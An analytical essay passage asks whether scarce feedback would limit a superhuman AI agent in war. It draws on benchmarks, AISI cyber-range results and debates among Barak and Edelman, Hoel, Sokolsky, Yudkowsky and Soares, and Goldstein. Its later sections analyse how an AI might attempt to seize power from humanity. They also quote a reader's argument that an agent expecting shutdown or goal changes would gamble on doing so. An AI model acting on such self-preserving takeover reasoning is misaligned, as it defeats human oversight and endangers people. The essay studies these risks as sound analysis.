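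A result of "won" or "lost" can at best halve the number of possibilities. Narrowing 100 million possible rules to one would take at least 27 such results, even if luck played no part. An agent that records how a battle went hour by hour could learn far more than one that records only who won, but it needs the right concepts beforehand. A learner who had never thought of reversing a word would learn little from seeing "ALICE" become "ECILA", and a general who meets a new kind of weapon may have the same problem.

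Simple decision rules also help when there are few examples. *Learning From Small Samples* examined rules that rely on a single clue, consider clues one at a time, or count them with equal weight. A few examples were enough for substantial progress. Because these rules are simple, they can be learned quickly, but they would miss an enemy's more complicated habits.

### Testing one assumption

Testing a whole plan may take hundreds of trials, but the plan may depend on one doubtful fact that a single test can check. A probe is a small real action taken mainly to learn how the world or an opponent responds.

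American codebreakers carried out a famous probe before the battle of Midway. They believed that "AF" in Japanese messages meant Midway, but not everyone in Washington agreed. So they had the garrison at Midway announce in an unencrypted radio message that its fresh-water plant had broken down. A Japanese message soon reported that AF was short of water. The probe took little effort, and it could be quick and decisive because it tested only the meaning of two letters. It didn't show what the Japanese carriers would do if an American fleet appeared.

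Bayes' rule gives the value of a probe:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this result if the assumption is true ÷ chance of it if false)

Suppose the assumption has even odds of being true and the probe gives the right answer 90% of the time. A favourable result multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9, which makes the assumption 90% likely. A second favourable result from an independent probe raises the odds to 81 to 1, or about 99%. If the second probe contradicts the first, the odds return to even. If the assumption had only a 10% chance to begin with, one favourable result raises it only to 50%.

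Probing an assumption that many plans share can do more good than a wider search. In the earlier example, the war plans all rely on an aircraft supposedly invisible to radar. The best-looking plan is worth 1.5 if the aircraft really is invisible and −8.5 if it is not, while staying at peace is worth zero. At even odds, attacking is worth −3.5 on average. One favourable probe raises that to 0.5, and a second raises it to about 1.4. Searching a billion plans instead of a million would have added only 0.4. An unfavourable result is just as useful, since it keeps the government out of a war it would probably lose.

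Two probes are worth less if the same thing can mislead both. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the enemy has arranged a deception that fools every probe, and that each probe is right 90% of the time overall. Two favourable results then give about 94% confidence, and a third does not raise it. To become more confident, the agent would need a different kind of evidence, such as a captured radar.

### Ten parts that work

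An agent could try to build a plan from tested parts. Suppose a plan has ten parts, each works 95% of the time, and all ten must work. If they fail independently, the plan succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). For the plan to succeed 90% of the time, each part would have to work about 99% of the time.

Testing each part of a plan separately does not show whether the parts fail independently. If a plan needs all ten of its parts to work, and each works 95% of the time, the whole plan could work anywhere from 50% of the time, if no two failures ever coincide, to 95%, if a single cause such as bad weather accounts for all the failures. This range assumes that each part works as well alongside the others as it did alone, but two parts might need the same tanker aircraft at the same hour. Ten parts can form 1,013 different groups of two or more, too many to test in a real conflict.

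The American attempt to rescue hostages from Iran in April 1980 failed at one of these joins. Eight helicopters set out for a landing site in the desert. The plan needed six to go on, but only five could continue, so the commanders called off the mission. As the force was leaving, a helicopter hit a transport aircraft and eight men died. A review led by Admiral James Holloway criticised the planners for never holding a full rehearsal with the whole force. They had trained the units separately, largely to keep the operation secret.

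### What a probe gives away

Testing a strategy often conflicts with keeping it secret. Trying the whole strategy can remove the element of surprise, and even testing one assumption may show the enemy what the agent is interested in.

The British commandos who seized parts of a German radar in February 1942 brought home valuable knowledge, but the Germans also learned from the raid. They put barbed wire around other radar stations, which made the stations easier for the British to find in aerial photographs. The British, fearing a raid in return, moved their own radar research establishment inland from the coast.

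Small risks of discovery also add up. If each probe has a 1% chance of being noticed, a hundred independent probes have a 63% chance of at least one discovery. An enemy who notices a probe may hide information or, worse, plant false information. If Japanese intelligence had suspected the message about the water plant, it could have sent a false reply and left the Americans more confident in a wrong conclusion. In a nuclear crisis, the other side might even mistake a probe for the start of an attack.

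### Counting actions in unfamiliar games

The best public measure of sample efficiency in AI systems is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation, a research non-profit, released in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click cells. The player has to discover the rules, and even the aim, by acting, and each game gets harder with each level (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

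The score for a completed level is

(*h* ÷ *a*)²

where *a* is the number of actions the AI system took and *h* is the number for a typical person among those who completed the level. A cap limits the credit for beating the human figure. A system that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Only actions that affect the game count, so a system may think for as long as it likes between them.

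Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished it. So the foundation's claim that humans can solve every game means that some people can. The human standard is also based on an ordinary person who completed the level, not an expert.

At the March release, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports newer results that the foundation published on 4 December. In the table, a harness is the software that passes the game's pictures to a model and manages its notes. The standard harness is the same for every company, and the adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves.

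| Results from | Model | Standard harness | With adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In one run with the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many per level. This surprised the foundation that built the test, which had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in the number of actions they used.

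The gap between the two columns is also informative. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than Astra, solved all six levels once it could keep its earlier reasoning. A model that loses its reasoning may have to use real actions to rediscover things, so a good memory can be as useful as many extra trials to an agent that has few.

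GPT-6 Astra also turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of rules and planned with them. When the testers let it write and run programs, it built maze solvers, models of moving guards, and a tool that compared its predictions with what the game then did. In effect, it made its own simulator from a small number of real actions. Some entries in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* require this approach by design. One of them, Retrodict, must show that a guess about the rules fits everything recorded so far before it can take another real action.

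### How far do the puzzles resemble conflict?

A test that penalises every action is closer to war than one that allows unlimited games, but its games are still easier to learn from than war. After each action, the player immediately sees the complete result. An image of 4,096 cells in 16 colours can carry up to 16,384 bits, while a report of only victory or defeat carries at most one. The rules are also deterministic, so the player can learn what a button does by pressing it once. If the button only raised the chance of success from 50% to 60%, the player would need hundreds of presses to detect the effect.

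The game also waits while the player thinks, and the player can undo the last move. Some games contain guards and patrols, but these do not study the player or prepare a deception. ARC Prize itself says the games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) argues that comparing action counts shows how efficiently a system behaves but not how well it can adapt. A model might do well because it has practised on many similar puzzles. The foundation suspects this happened with its two earlier tests, because Google's Gemini 3 used their colour code correctly without being told it. For the third test, the foundation kept the main games private and made them different from the public ones, which reduces the problem. People also bring years of practice with objects and games to the test.

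Still, the jump from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months makes it hard to argue that AI systems must always need far more experience than people. The ability to work out an unfamiliar machine or defence quickly probably carries over to conflict, when the machine or defence responds clearly and consistently. That could be a large advantage in the first days of a war, but a much smaller one in judging whether the enemy's government will give in.

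### Persuasion

Some parts of a conflict allow many trials. A researcher can ask people for their opinion, let them talk with a program for a few minutes, and ask them again. With enough volunteers, even a comparison that needs 780 trials might take only an afternoon.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments of this kind with 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made models up to 27% more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This is a familiar hazard of learning from a score, since the score was based on whether people changed their minds and not on whether the claims were true. The score was also based only on what people said, which is weaker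 evidence of persuasion than a costly act such as a donation.

An agent could use persuasion in a conflict to recruit helpers, spread rumours or discourage conscripts, and it would find out within days which messages worked. Persuading an enemy president to accept a settlement would be harder, because the agent has only one president to try messages on, his advisers will argue back, and he has good reason to distrust the agent. Slow effects are hard to learn from even in experiments, since it takes a month to find out whether a changed opinion lasts a month.

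### Computer networks

Another reason an agent gets quick feedback in computer security is that a test network can run the same software as a real one. A copy of a program can behave exactly like the original, unlike a copy of a radar station, which behaves only roughly like the real one.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, which it calls ranges, to test what AI models can do. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) presents the newest, Zero Energy. Earlier ranges contained a weakness that the builders had planted for the models to find, but Zero Energy had none that its builders knew of. They spent five months building it and expected every model released in 2026 to fail, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

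GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the protected part of the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 it was able to finish. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical run by the newest model took about 15 hours and cost $168. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) relays AISI's account that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and combined what they learned. Such a model can run its trials during the task, because a failed experiment takes only a few minutes.

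The gap between this test and a real attack is still considerable. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network was small, had no real users and lacked the outside services on which most companies rely. No security team was watching it or responding. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber-security authority, warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but he still called it a significant step up.

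Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 22% on this network. As evidence about other networks, the 12 runs are closer to a sample of one.

Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, drew on a workshop of 25 specialists to explain where such gaps arise for agents that defend networks. They consider it feasible to simulate the machines accurately, but harder to simulate the people. If the simulated attackers are too simple or predictable, the agent learns a defence that fails against real ones. If the simulation lacks ordinary users, the agent may learn to protect the network by disrupting their work. Human behaviour is therefore the least reliable part of the simulation, even though networks are the targets engineers can copy most closely.

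An attacker's advantage may also be brief. Defenders can repair a weakness once they discover it, and an agent that had practised on a copy made before the repair would have to start that part of its plan again.

### Many copies, few events

Many copies of a software agent can run at once, and each can pass on what it learns. This is a great advantage in tasks that offer many trials. If a thousand copies each hold one conversation or fly one drone, they can all have the lessons of a thousand trials that evening. Human organisations share lessons too, as the Royal Navy's tactical school did with some 5,000 officers, but a course takes days and people forget much of it.

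Another benefit of simultaneous trials is that they can all finish before the enemy has responded to any of them. But they all test the enemy as he was on that day, and no copy can use the first result to design a better second trial. An agent would probably do best with several rounds of trials, if the enemy gave it the time. Copies can also share a mistake as quickly as a useful lesson. A human army with a bad idea usually has some units that never adopted it, whereas a thousand updated copies may all fail in the same way.

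Copies help much less when there is only one event to learn from. Suppose an analyst judges how good a plan was from a single battle. Luck in the battle gives the estimate an error with a spread of 3, and the analyst's misreading of the evidence adds an independent error with a spread of 4. The combined spread is √(3² + 4²), or 5. If a thousand analysts with independent misreadings average their estimates, the misreadings nearly cancel and the spread falls to about 3. Adding more analysts can't reduce it below 3, because the luck in that battle shifts all their estimates by the same amount.

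Copies of one program would do worse than those thousand analysts, because the copies tend to misread things in the same way. If half the variance of their misreadings is shared, averaging a thousand estimates reduces the spread only from 5 to about 4.1. The advice to collect several interpretations works best when the interpreters differ. A few historians, some officers from both sides and two or three unrelated AI systems might learn more from one battle than any number of identical copies.

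## Does scarce feedback put humans and a superhuman agent on equal terms?

Luck in a single battle misleads a thousand copies of an agent as badly as it misleads one general. Several writers have concluded from limits of this kind that a superhuman agent would have little advantage over people in a real conflict. Their combined reasoning has four steps:

1. An agent finds better strategies than humans do mainly by trying many and keeping the ones that work.
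2. Real conflict allows few trials.
3. Simulation cannot replace the missing trials.
4. So the agent's advantage over humans in real conflict is small.

This is the equalizing argument. No single writer defends all of it, and most who defend parts of it are thinking of an AI system fighting humanity as a whole, not one state fighting another.

### Scarcity limits both sides

The evidence for the middle two steps is mixed. Armies can try a campaign only a few times, but they can test a drone thousands of times. Simulators have replaced most real practice in flying, but they are poor at predicting what an enemy government will do. Even if both steps held everywhere, the humans would lack trials too, so the shortage would make the sides equal only if the difference between them came mainly from trials.

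Suppose, to take an invented example, that two planners estimate the value of the same plan. Before any trials, the human's estimates have an error with a spread of 2. The agent's have a spread of 1, because it reasons better. Each trial measures the plan's value with an error from luck, which has a spread of 3. If the errors are independent and both planners weigh the evidence correctly, the error that remains after *n* trials has a spread of

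1 ÷ √(1/*s*² + *n*/9)

where *s* is the planner's spread before any trials.

| Trials that both observe | Human's error | Agent's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.66 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

In this example, plentiful feedback makes the planners nearly equal, because after 100 trials both can rely on the record. The agent is still far ahead after one trial, when both have to rely on judgement.

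Now suppose the agent's judgement is no better than the human's, with a spread of 2, but it has run 1,000 trials in an accurate simulator. After one real trial, the agent's error is 0.09 and the human's is 1.66. Without the simulator, both errors would be 1.66. The equalizing argument applies to the case without the simulator, and AlphaZero fits that case well, since it started from random numbers and learned everything except the rules from its own games. An agent that had studied history, science and human behaviour would know a great deal before its first trial, and the dispute is largely about how much that knowledge would help.

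Even chess only partly supports the idea that superhuman play depends on new strategies. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* points out that AlphaZero controlled the centre, protected its king and attacked weaknesses, as people do, but more effectively and consistently. It did not find a secret shortcut to victory. AlphaZero needed millions of games to acquire this skill, but it could then use it in positions it had never seen.

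### Barak and Edelman on long-range plans

Better judgement might still be worth little if nobody can see far ahead. Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, assume for the sake of argument that AI systems will one day far outperform people in many fields. They then distinguish goals by how soon people can judge the result. Engineers can check a bridge design before anyone builds it, but nobody can judge a country's ten-year strategy with confidence until it has been carried out.

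They claim that greater intelligence helps less the further an agent looks ahead. Large societies are chaotic, at least in the loose sense that small differences at the start grow until the outcome is unpredictable. They compare this to weather forecasting, where elaborate computer forecasts do much better than simple rules for a few days, but the advantage fades and eventually no forecaster can do better than the seasonal average.

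Training also gets harder as plans get longer. If each step of a plan has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, only about one attempt in 200 gets through 50 steps and gives the program a success to learn from. And no one in the real world can go back to an earlier position, as AlphaZero could.

Barak and Edelman also object to comparing an AI system with unaided people, because humans in such a conflict would have their own AI systems for short-term work such as writing software and finding security flaws. The proper comparison is like one between two companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other run entirely by AI. The AI chief executive might have a plan like a queen sacrifice in chess that only an enormous tree of moves and countermoves could justify. The board would have to follow the plan blindly for years, and Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such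 plans work outside games.

Chaos limits prediction. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that uncertainty at the scale of atoms can make visible motion unpredictable surprisingly soon, for any intelligence. But one side can still predict much further ahead than the other. Suppose that errors in a forecast double every two days, and that a human forecaster's initial error is a hundredth of the size that makes a forecast useless. The error reaches that size after log₂ 100, or about 6.6, doublings, which takes 13 days. An agent whose initial error was a thousand times smaller would get about 16.6 doublings, or 33 days. The thousandfold improvement adds only 20 days, so the returns diminish steeply, as Barak and Edelman say. But those 20 days would let the agent forecast the whole of a month-long war, while the humans could forecast less than half of it.

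An agent can also steer a system it can't predict. Readers discussing the AI Impacts essay *Superintelligence is not omniscience* on the forum LessWrong noted that repeated small corrections can keep a chaotic system on course, but only while the agent stays in contact with it. The racing drone Swift could make such corrections far more easily than a commander with late and unreliable reports.

The essay's evidence about human leaders is weaker. In Swedish army tests, men who later ran large companies had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and members of parliament 0.7, while doctors had scored 1.2. Barak and Edelman argue that leaders would come from the top 0.1% if processing information were the key to leadership. But in the same data, company heads' average score rises with company size, from 0.4 for firms of 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 for those with 250 or more. One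 critic added that when several qualities matter, selecting people for the other qualities lowers their average test score. We also can't infer much from differences among people about an agent far outside the human range.

Another reply is that the argument about horizons, even if entirely correct, doesn't help, because an agent with no advantage in long-range planning would make short, simple plans in fields where it did have an advantage, such as breaking into computers. Barak and Edelman can answer that humans would use short-term AI to secure those computers first. That may be right, but then the scarcity of trials would have little effect on the result, which would depend on whose tools were better and whether the humans' tools reliably did what their owners wanted.

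### A bad starting position

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, argues that resources can matter more than intelligence. In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, he argues that a machine a hundred times smarter than people would lose to an ordinary chess player if it had only its king and pawns. He thinks it would also lose to a strong human at StarCraft if it started 30 seconds late. A lone AI system at war with humanity would be even worse off, like a StarCraft player with a single unit on a map full of enemy bases.

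The essay on forecasting superintelligence estimates the effect of a similar handicap. It rates AlphaZero at about 3,500 Elo and values a pawn at about 200. Losing a queen would therefore cut AlphaZero's rating to about 1,500, and a grandmaster rated 2,500 should beat it easily. Extrapolating from a pawn to a queen is risky, however. Programmers have since built a version of Leela Chess Zero to play without its queen, and it has won fast games against titled players. A reply to the essay suggests comparing games by how much room they leave for strategy. A perfect player can only draw at noughts and crosses, but machines dominate people at chess and Go, which leave more room, and war leaves more still.

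Hoel's argument would hold even if the agent knew which plan was best, so it isn't really about feedback. It also depends on the agent starting with almost nothing. One of his readers thought it more likely that people would gradually hand their decisions to AI systems, in which case an agent might begin the conflict already running factories and supply lines. If one state used an agent against another, the agent would start with an army.

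Hoel also asks how a machine could conquer the world if it can't predict next week's weather. Another reader answered that it wouldn't need to predict the weather if its plan worked in any weather. Such plans exist, but they usually require more resources, since an army that prepares for rain and sun has to carry equipment for both.

### Thirty years for new technology

The case that even a superhuman agent needs trial and error is strongest in engineering. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI, argued in 2022 that a superhuman system could design unfamiliar technology and use it to destroy humanity almost at once. Sokolsky (2022), in *Contra EY*, replied that even a far more intelligent designer would have to test its inventions and would need people to carry out the tests.

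Sokolsky concedes that people have sometimes built things very quickly. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days during the Second World War. But such projects drew on decades of earlier work, and he thinks wholly new technologies are a better guide.

| Technology | Interval | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | Wright brothers' first work to mass production | 27 |
| Submarine | Early working model to one able to sink a warship | 63 |
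| Atomic bomb | Einstein's relativity paper to Hiroshima | 40 |
| mRNA vaccine | First synthesis to mass production | 36 |

He predicts from such cases that an AI system would need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots instead of people for its supplies.

These intervals depend heavily on the starting point chosen. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945, so a determined government needed six and a half years. A reader pointed out that some 200,000 aeroplanes had served in the First World War, well before the mass production in Sokolsky's figure. Others noted that inventors often neglected a technology for years or had to wait for better materials. An AI system with human help would probably go faster, though the need for secrecy might slow it down. So 30 years looks too long as a minimum, but a project that takes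 six years and vast factories does not happen "almost at once".

Readers also discussed under the essay whether simulation could replace the tests. One said that engineers trade accuracy for speed, and described an AI program that cut a calculation from three hours to three seconds with 94% accuracy. The reader added that a sensible engineer would still run the slow version before paying for manufacture. Another replied that an agent does not have to solve every hard problem, because it can choose designs that are easy to simulate, leave a margin for error and keep several backups.

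A war planner can do the same, at the cost of giving up some of the cleverest options.

Sokolsky's estimate also doesn't apply to a plan that uses weapons armies already have. He accepts that some disasters need no new technology, and thinks AI would increase the risk of these only somewhat. A reader thought this understated the added risk, because few people are both able and willing to cause such disasters, and an AI system might be both.

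### How much can reasoning replace tests?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give their fullest answer to the claim about trials in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It*. They agree that some waiting is unavoidable. Suppose a shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse would cut the trip to 72 minutes, so the whole trip would be only two and a half times as fast.

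But they argue that thought can reduce the number of tests as well as the time between them. A better reasoner may see that old observations already contain the answer. It may find a quicker test, or run several at once and separate the results. It can also skip the test and prepare for each of its best guesses. They say the builders of the first GPS satellites provided one clock that followed Einstein's theory and one that did not, so the system would work either way.

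Einstein is their main example. By their count, his general theory of relativity went eight years without a test on new data, until the solar eclipse of 1919. They say the delay held up no real progress, because the theory already explained a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. Careful thinkers could tell that Einstein was right from evidence they already had.

Mercury's drift also provides a counterexample. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to predict an unseen planet, and observers found Neptune almost exactly where he said. He later used the same method to explain Mercury's drift, predicting a planet he called Vulcan, which does not exist. It took telescope observations to show which prediction was right. A better reasoner might have considered more theories, but Le Verrier was among the best of his century.

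A discovery made from little data can also depend on a good deal of other people's work. According to Derman in *The limitations of machine learning in finding the laws of nature*, Newton did no experiments to find his law of gravitation. He started from Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which had taken 40 years and many mistakes to work out. In 1801 Carl Friedrich Gauss calculated the orbit of the asteroid Ceres from a few weeks of observations, but he could build on both Kepler and Newton. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* argues more generally that new knowledge has to build on what a learner already knows.

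A superhuman agent would inherit everything that people have written down, but military theory contains nothing as reliable as Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Lanchester's equations need new parameter values for every battle, and opponents, unlike planets, can change their behavior in response to a prediction.

Some AI researchers expect both effects. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five people from leading AI companies about what would happen if a company replaced each employee with 30 digital copies that thought 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much thinking in total. They expected the computing power for experiments to become the bottleneck, but also thought that AI could get considerably more out of each experiment. Five people are a small sample, and AI experiments give much clearer results than wars do.

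Yudkowsky and Soares also compare software, which engineers release unfinished and repair, with space probes, which engineers try hard to get right before launch. People do adapt when trials are expensive, but careful design can still fail repeatedly. NASA's first six Ranger probes all failed before the seventh sent back close pictures of the Moon in 1964, and few governments could keep going through that many failed invasions.

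### Old methods, faster

An agent might not need an untried strategy, because a tested one can still be new to its opponent. In November 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in the middle of his army. Pizarro was repeating a plan that had worked for Hernán Cortés, who seized the Aztec ruler Moctezuma thirteen years earlier. Atahualpa knew nothing of Mexico and walked into the trap. The Spaniards also had steel, horses and an Inca civil war to exploit, so the plan alone does not explain their success. An agent that remembered every recorded campaign would find more tested strategies unknown to its opponent than any general staff would.

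Speed is another advantage that doesn't depend on novel strategies. Suppose a human staff takes 24 hours to revise its orders, an agent takes 10 minutes, and the troops on either side need 6 hours to carry them out and report back. In a 30-day campaign, the human staff can correct its plan 24 times and the agent about 117 times. The agent revises its orders 144 times as fast but gets only about five times as many corrections, because it still has to wait 6 hours for the troops each time. That is still a large advantage, since it makes feedback less scarce for the agent.

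Coordination could add to the agent's advantage. A single agent directing ships, aircraft and supplies would avoid the confusion between separate headquarters as long as its messages got through, so an enemy would have a strong reason to jam them.

Speed and coordination matter less in the decision to go to war, which a government cannot revise, than in the fighting.

### Forecasting, where nobody gets a trial

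Forecasting is the best test of judgement without trials, because a forecaster cannot rerun an election. Philip Tetlock's study of 284 political experts found that simple rules, such as projecting recent trends forward, did better than most of them. The experts' accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years away. This fits Barak and Edelman's claim, and they quote Tetlock's advice to focus on moderately difficult questions, where effort helps most.

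At shorter range, some people forecast much better than others, and Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers called the best of them superforecasters. In a 2015 study, Mellers found that they could tell what would happen from what would not 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Within a year, then, better judgement let people forecast five times as far ahead with the same reliability.

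In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world gradually, because people need time to turn new abilities into products and adopt them. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events.

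In February 2026 that prediction still seemed likely to hold. Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting contests, said that its professional forecasters were ahead of AI models and would probably stay ahead until mid-2027. In July an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI systems had matched superforecasters on the institute's own questions. On 5 September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth.

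*AI is Not Normal Technology* lists the forecasting prediction among those that events have falsified or soon will. "Soon will" seems fairer, because AI has drawn level with human forecasters but not taken a meaningful lead, and the prediction allowed people to work in teams with simple automated tools. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, likens the tournaments to exhibition matches. But the trend is clear, and anyone who based the equalizing argument on human superiority at forecasting now needs another basis for it.

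Profits on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, look even more impressive, but they are weaker evidence of skill than a tournament in which everyone answers the same questions. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. A trader with no skill who made only fair bets would have at most one chance in about 55,000 of doing that. But the two largest markets have millions of American users, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. If a million people had tried it, luck could have made as many as 18 of them equally rich. Few people bet so boldly, so skill probably played a part. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports another founder's claim to have beaten the stock market by 25%, but says this could be luck.

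Fast research helps these systems succeed. *Tetlock Among the Machines* reports that they do in half an hour the research that would take its author a week, and one of them read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Their developers can also wipe a system's memory, give it only the information available before some past event, and have it forecast that event again with different instructions, which is impossible with a person. A single election can thus provide many practice runs. But the developers still learn only how that one election turned out, so they may tune the system to accidents of that election.

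A war planner, however, needs to forecast what would happen *if* the army attacked and whether the attack would be the cause. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The specialists interviewed for the paper expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

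Feedback is scarce here as well, because nobody finds out what would have followed an attack that never happened. Most tournament questions resolve within months, so the results cannot refute Barak and Edelman's claim about plans that take years. Contestants in the Metaculus Cup also didn't have to predict the actions of an enemy who was reading their predictions.

### Who can afford to fail?

Even if both sides judged plans equally well, one might be able to survive more mistakes than the other. Suppose each of an agent's attempts to seize power has a 10% chance of success. If the agent can survive each failure and make ten attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 65%. But if the defenders learn enough from each failure to halve the agent's chance on the next attempt, its overall chance over ten attempts is only about 19%.

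Whether the agent survives a failure depends on its situation. Sokolsky thinks a rational AI system would wait until it no longer needed human power stations and factories, because people would turn against the machines after a failed attempt. One of his readers disagreed, arguing that an agent that expected people to shut it down or change its goals anyway would have little to lose by gambling. Scarce feedback lowers such an agent's chance of success but doesn't give it a reason to wait.

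Humans have more to lose from a gamble, but they can usually survive a partial defeat, and they have some ability to learn from it if they notice the agent's attempt. If they mistook a failed attempt for an ordinary software fault, only the agent would learn from it.

The agent's developers might keep a copy of it and test it thousands of times, as researchers did with the Go program KataGo. This could give humans a valuable simulator of the agent, which has no copy of humanity to practise on. The advantage lasts only while the copy behaves in tests as the agent would in a conflict, and it disappears if the agent changes or belongs to a foreign government.

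In a war between two states, the side without the superhuman agent could easily have better records of its own weapons and better spies in the enemy's ministries, which would give it the better simulator.

### When each side expects to win

The argument that scarce feedback puts humans and a superhuman agent on equal terms overlooks that, if nobody has ever fought such an agent, nobody knows how strong it is. The philosopher Simon Goldstein discusses a similar problem in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which applies the bargaining model, a standard theory of war, to AI systems with broadly human abilities.

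War destroys things that both sides want, so in the simplest version of the model some peaceful division is better for both than fighting. Suppose the two sides are disputing something worth 100, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each. If both think the agent has a 60% chance of winning, the agent expects 60 − 10 = 50 from a war and the humans expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any deal that gives the agent between 50 and 70 is better for both than war.

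Now suppose that the agent puts its chance at 80% and the humans put it at 40%. The agent will not accept less than 70, and the humans will not give up more than 50, so no deal satisfies both. More generally, a deal exists only if

*p* − *q* ≤ total cost of war ÷ value of the prize

where *p* is the agent's estimate of its own chance and *q* is the humans' estimate of the same chance. Here the right side is 0.2 and the gap between the estimates is 0.4.

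Goldstein argues that such gaps are especially likely between AI systems and humans. People find it hard to measure what an AI system can do or to understand how it works, and the two sides may analyse the same information differently. Past wars would do little to narrow the gap, since neither side would have fought one like this before, just as neither Enthoven nor the general had fought a nuclear war. An agent that had picked the best-looking of a million simulated plans might also be far too confident, unless it allowed for its simulator's errors.

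Trust is also a problem. If AI systems are improving quickly, a deal that suits both sides today may not suit the AI system next year, when it is stronger. The humans can foresee this and may prefer to fight while they still have a chance of winning.

So scarce feedback could leave a superhuman agent with an advantage and still make the conflict more dangerous for both sides. Goldstein recommends better measurement of AI abilities, which would bring the two estimates closer together. Tests on computer networks and unfamiliar puzzles can measure some of these abilities. The abilities that would matter most in a war are harder to demonstrate, because an agent that revealed an untried strategy to prove its strength would give its opponent time to prepare.
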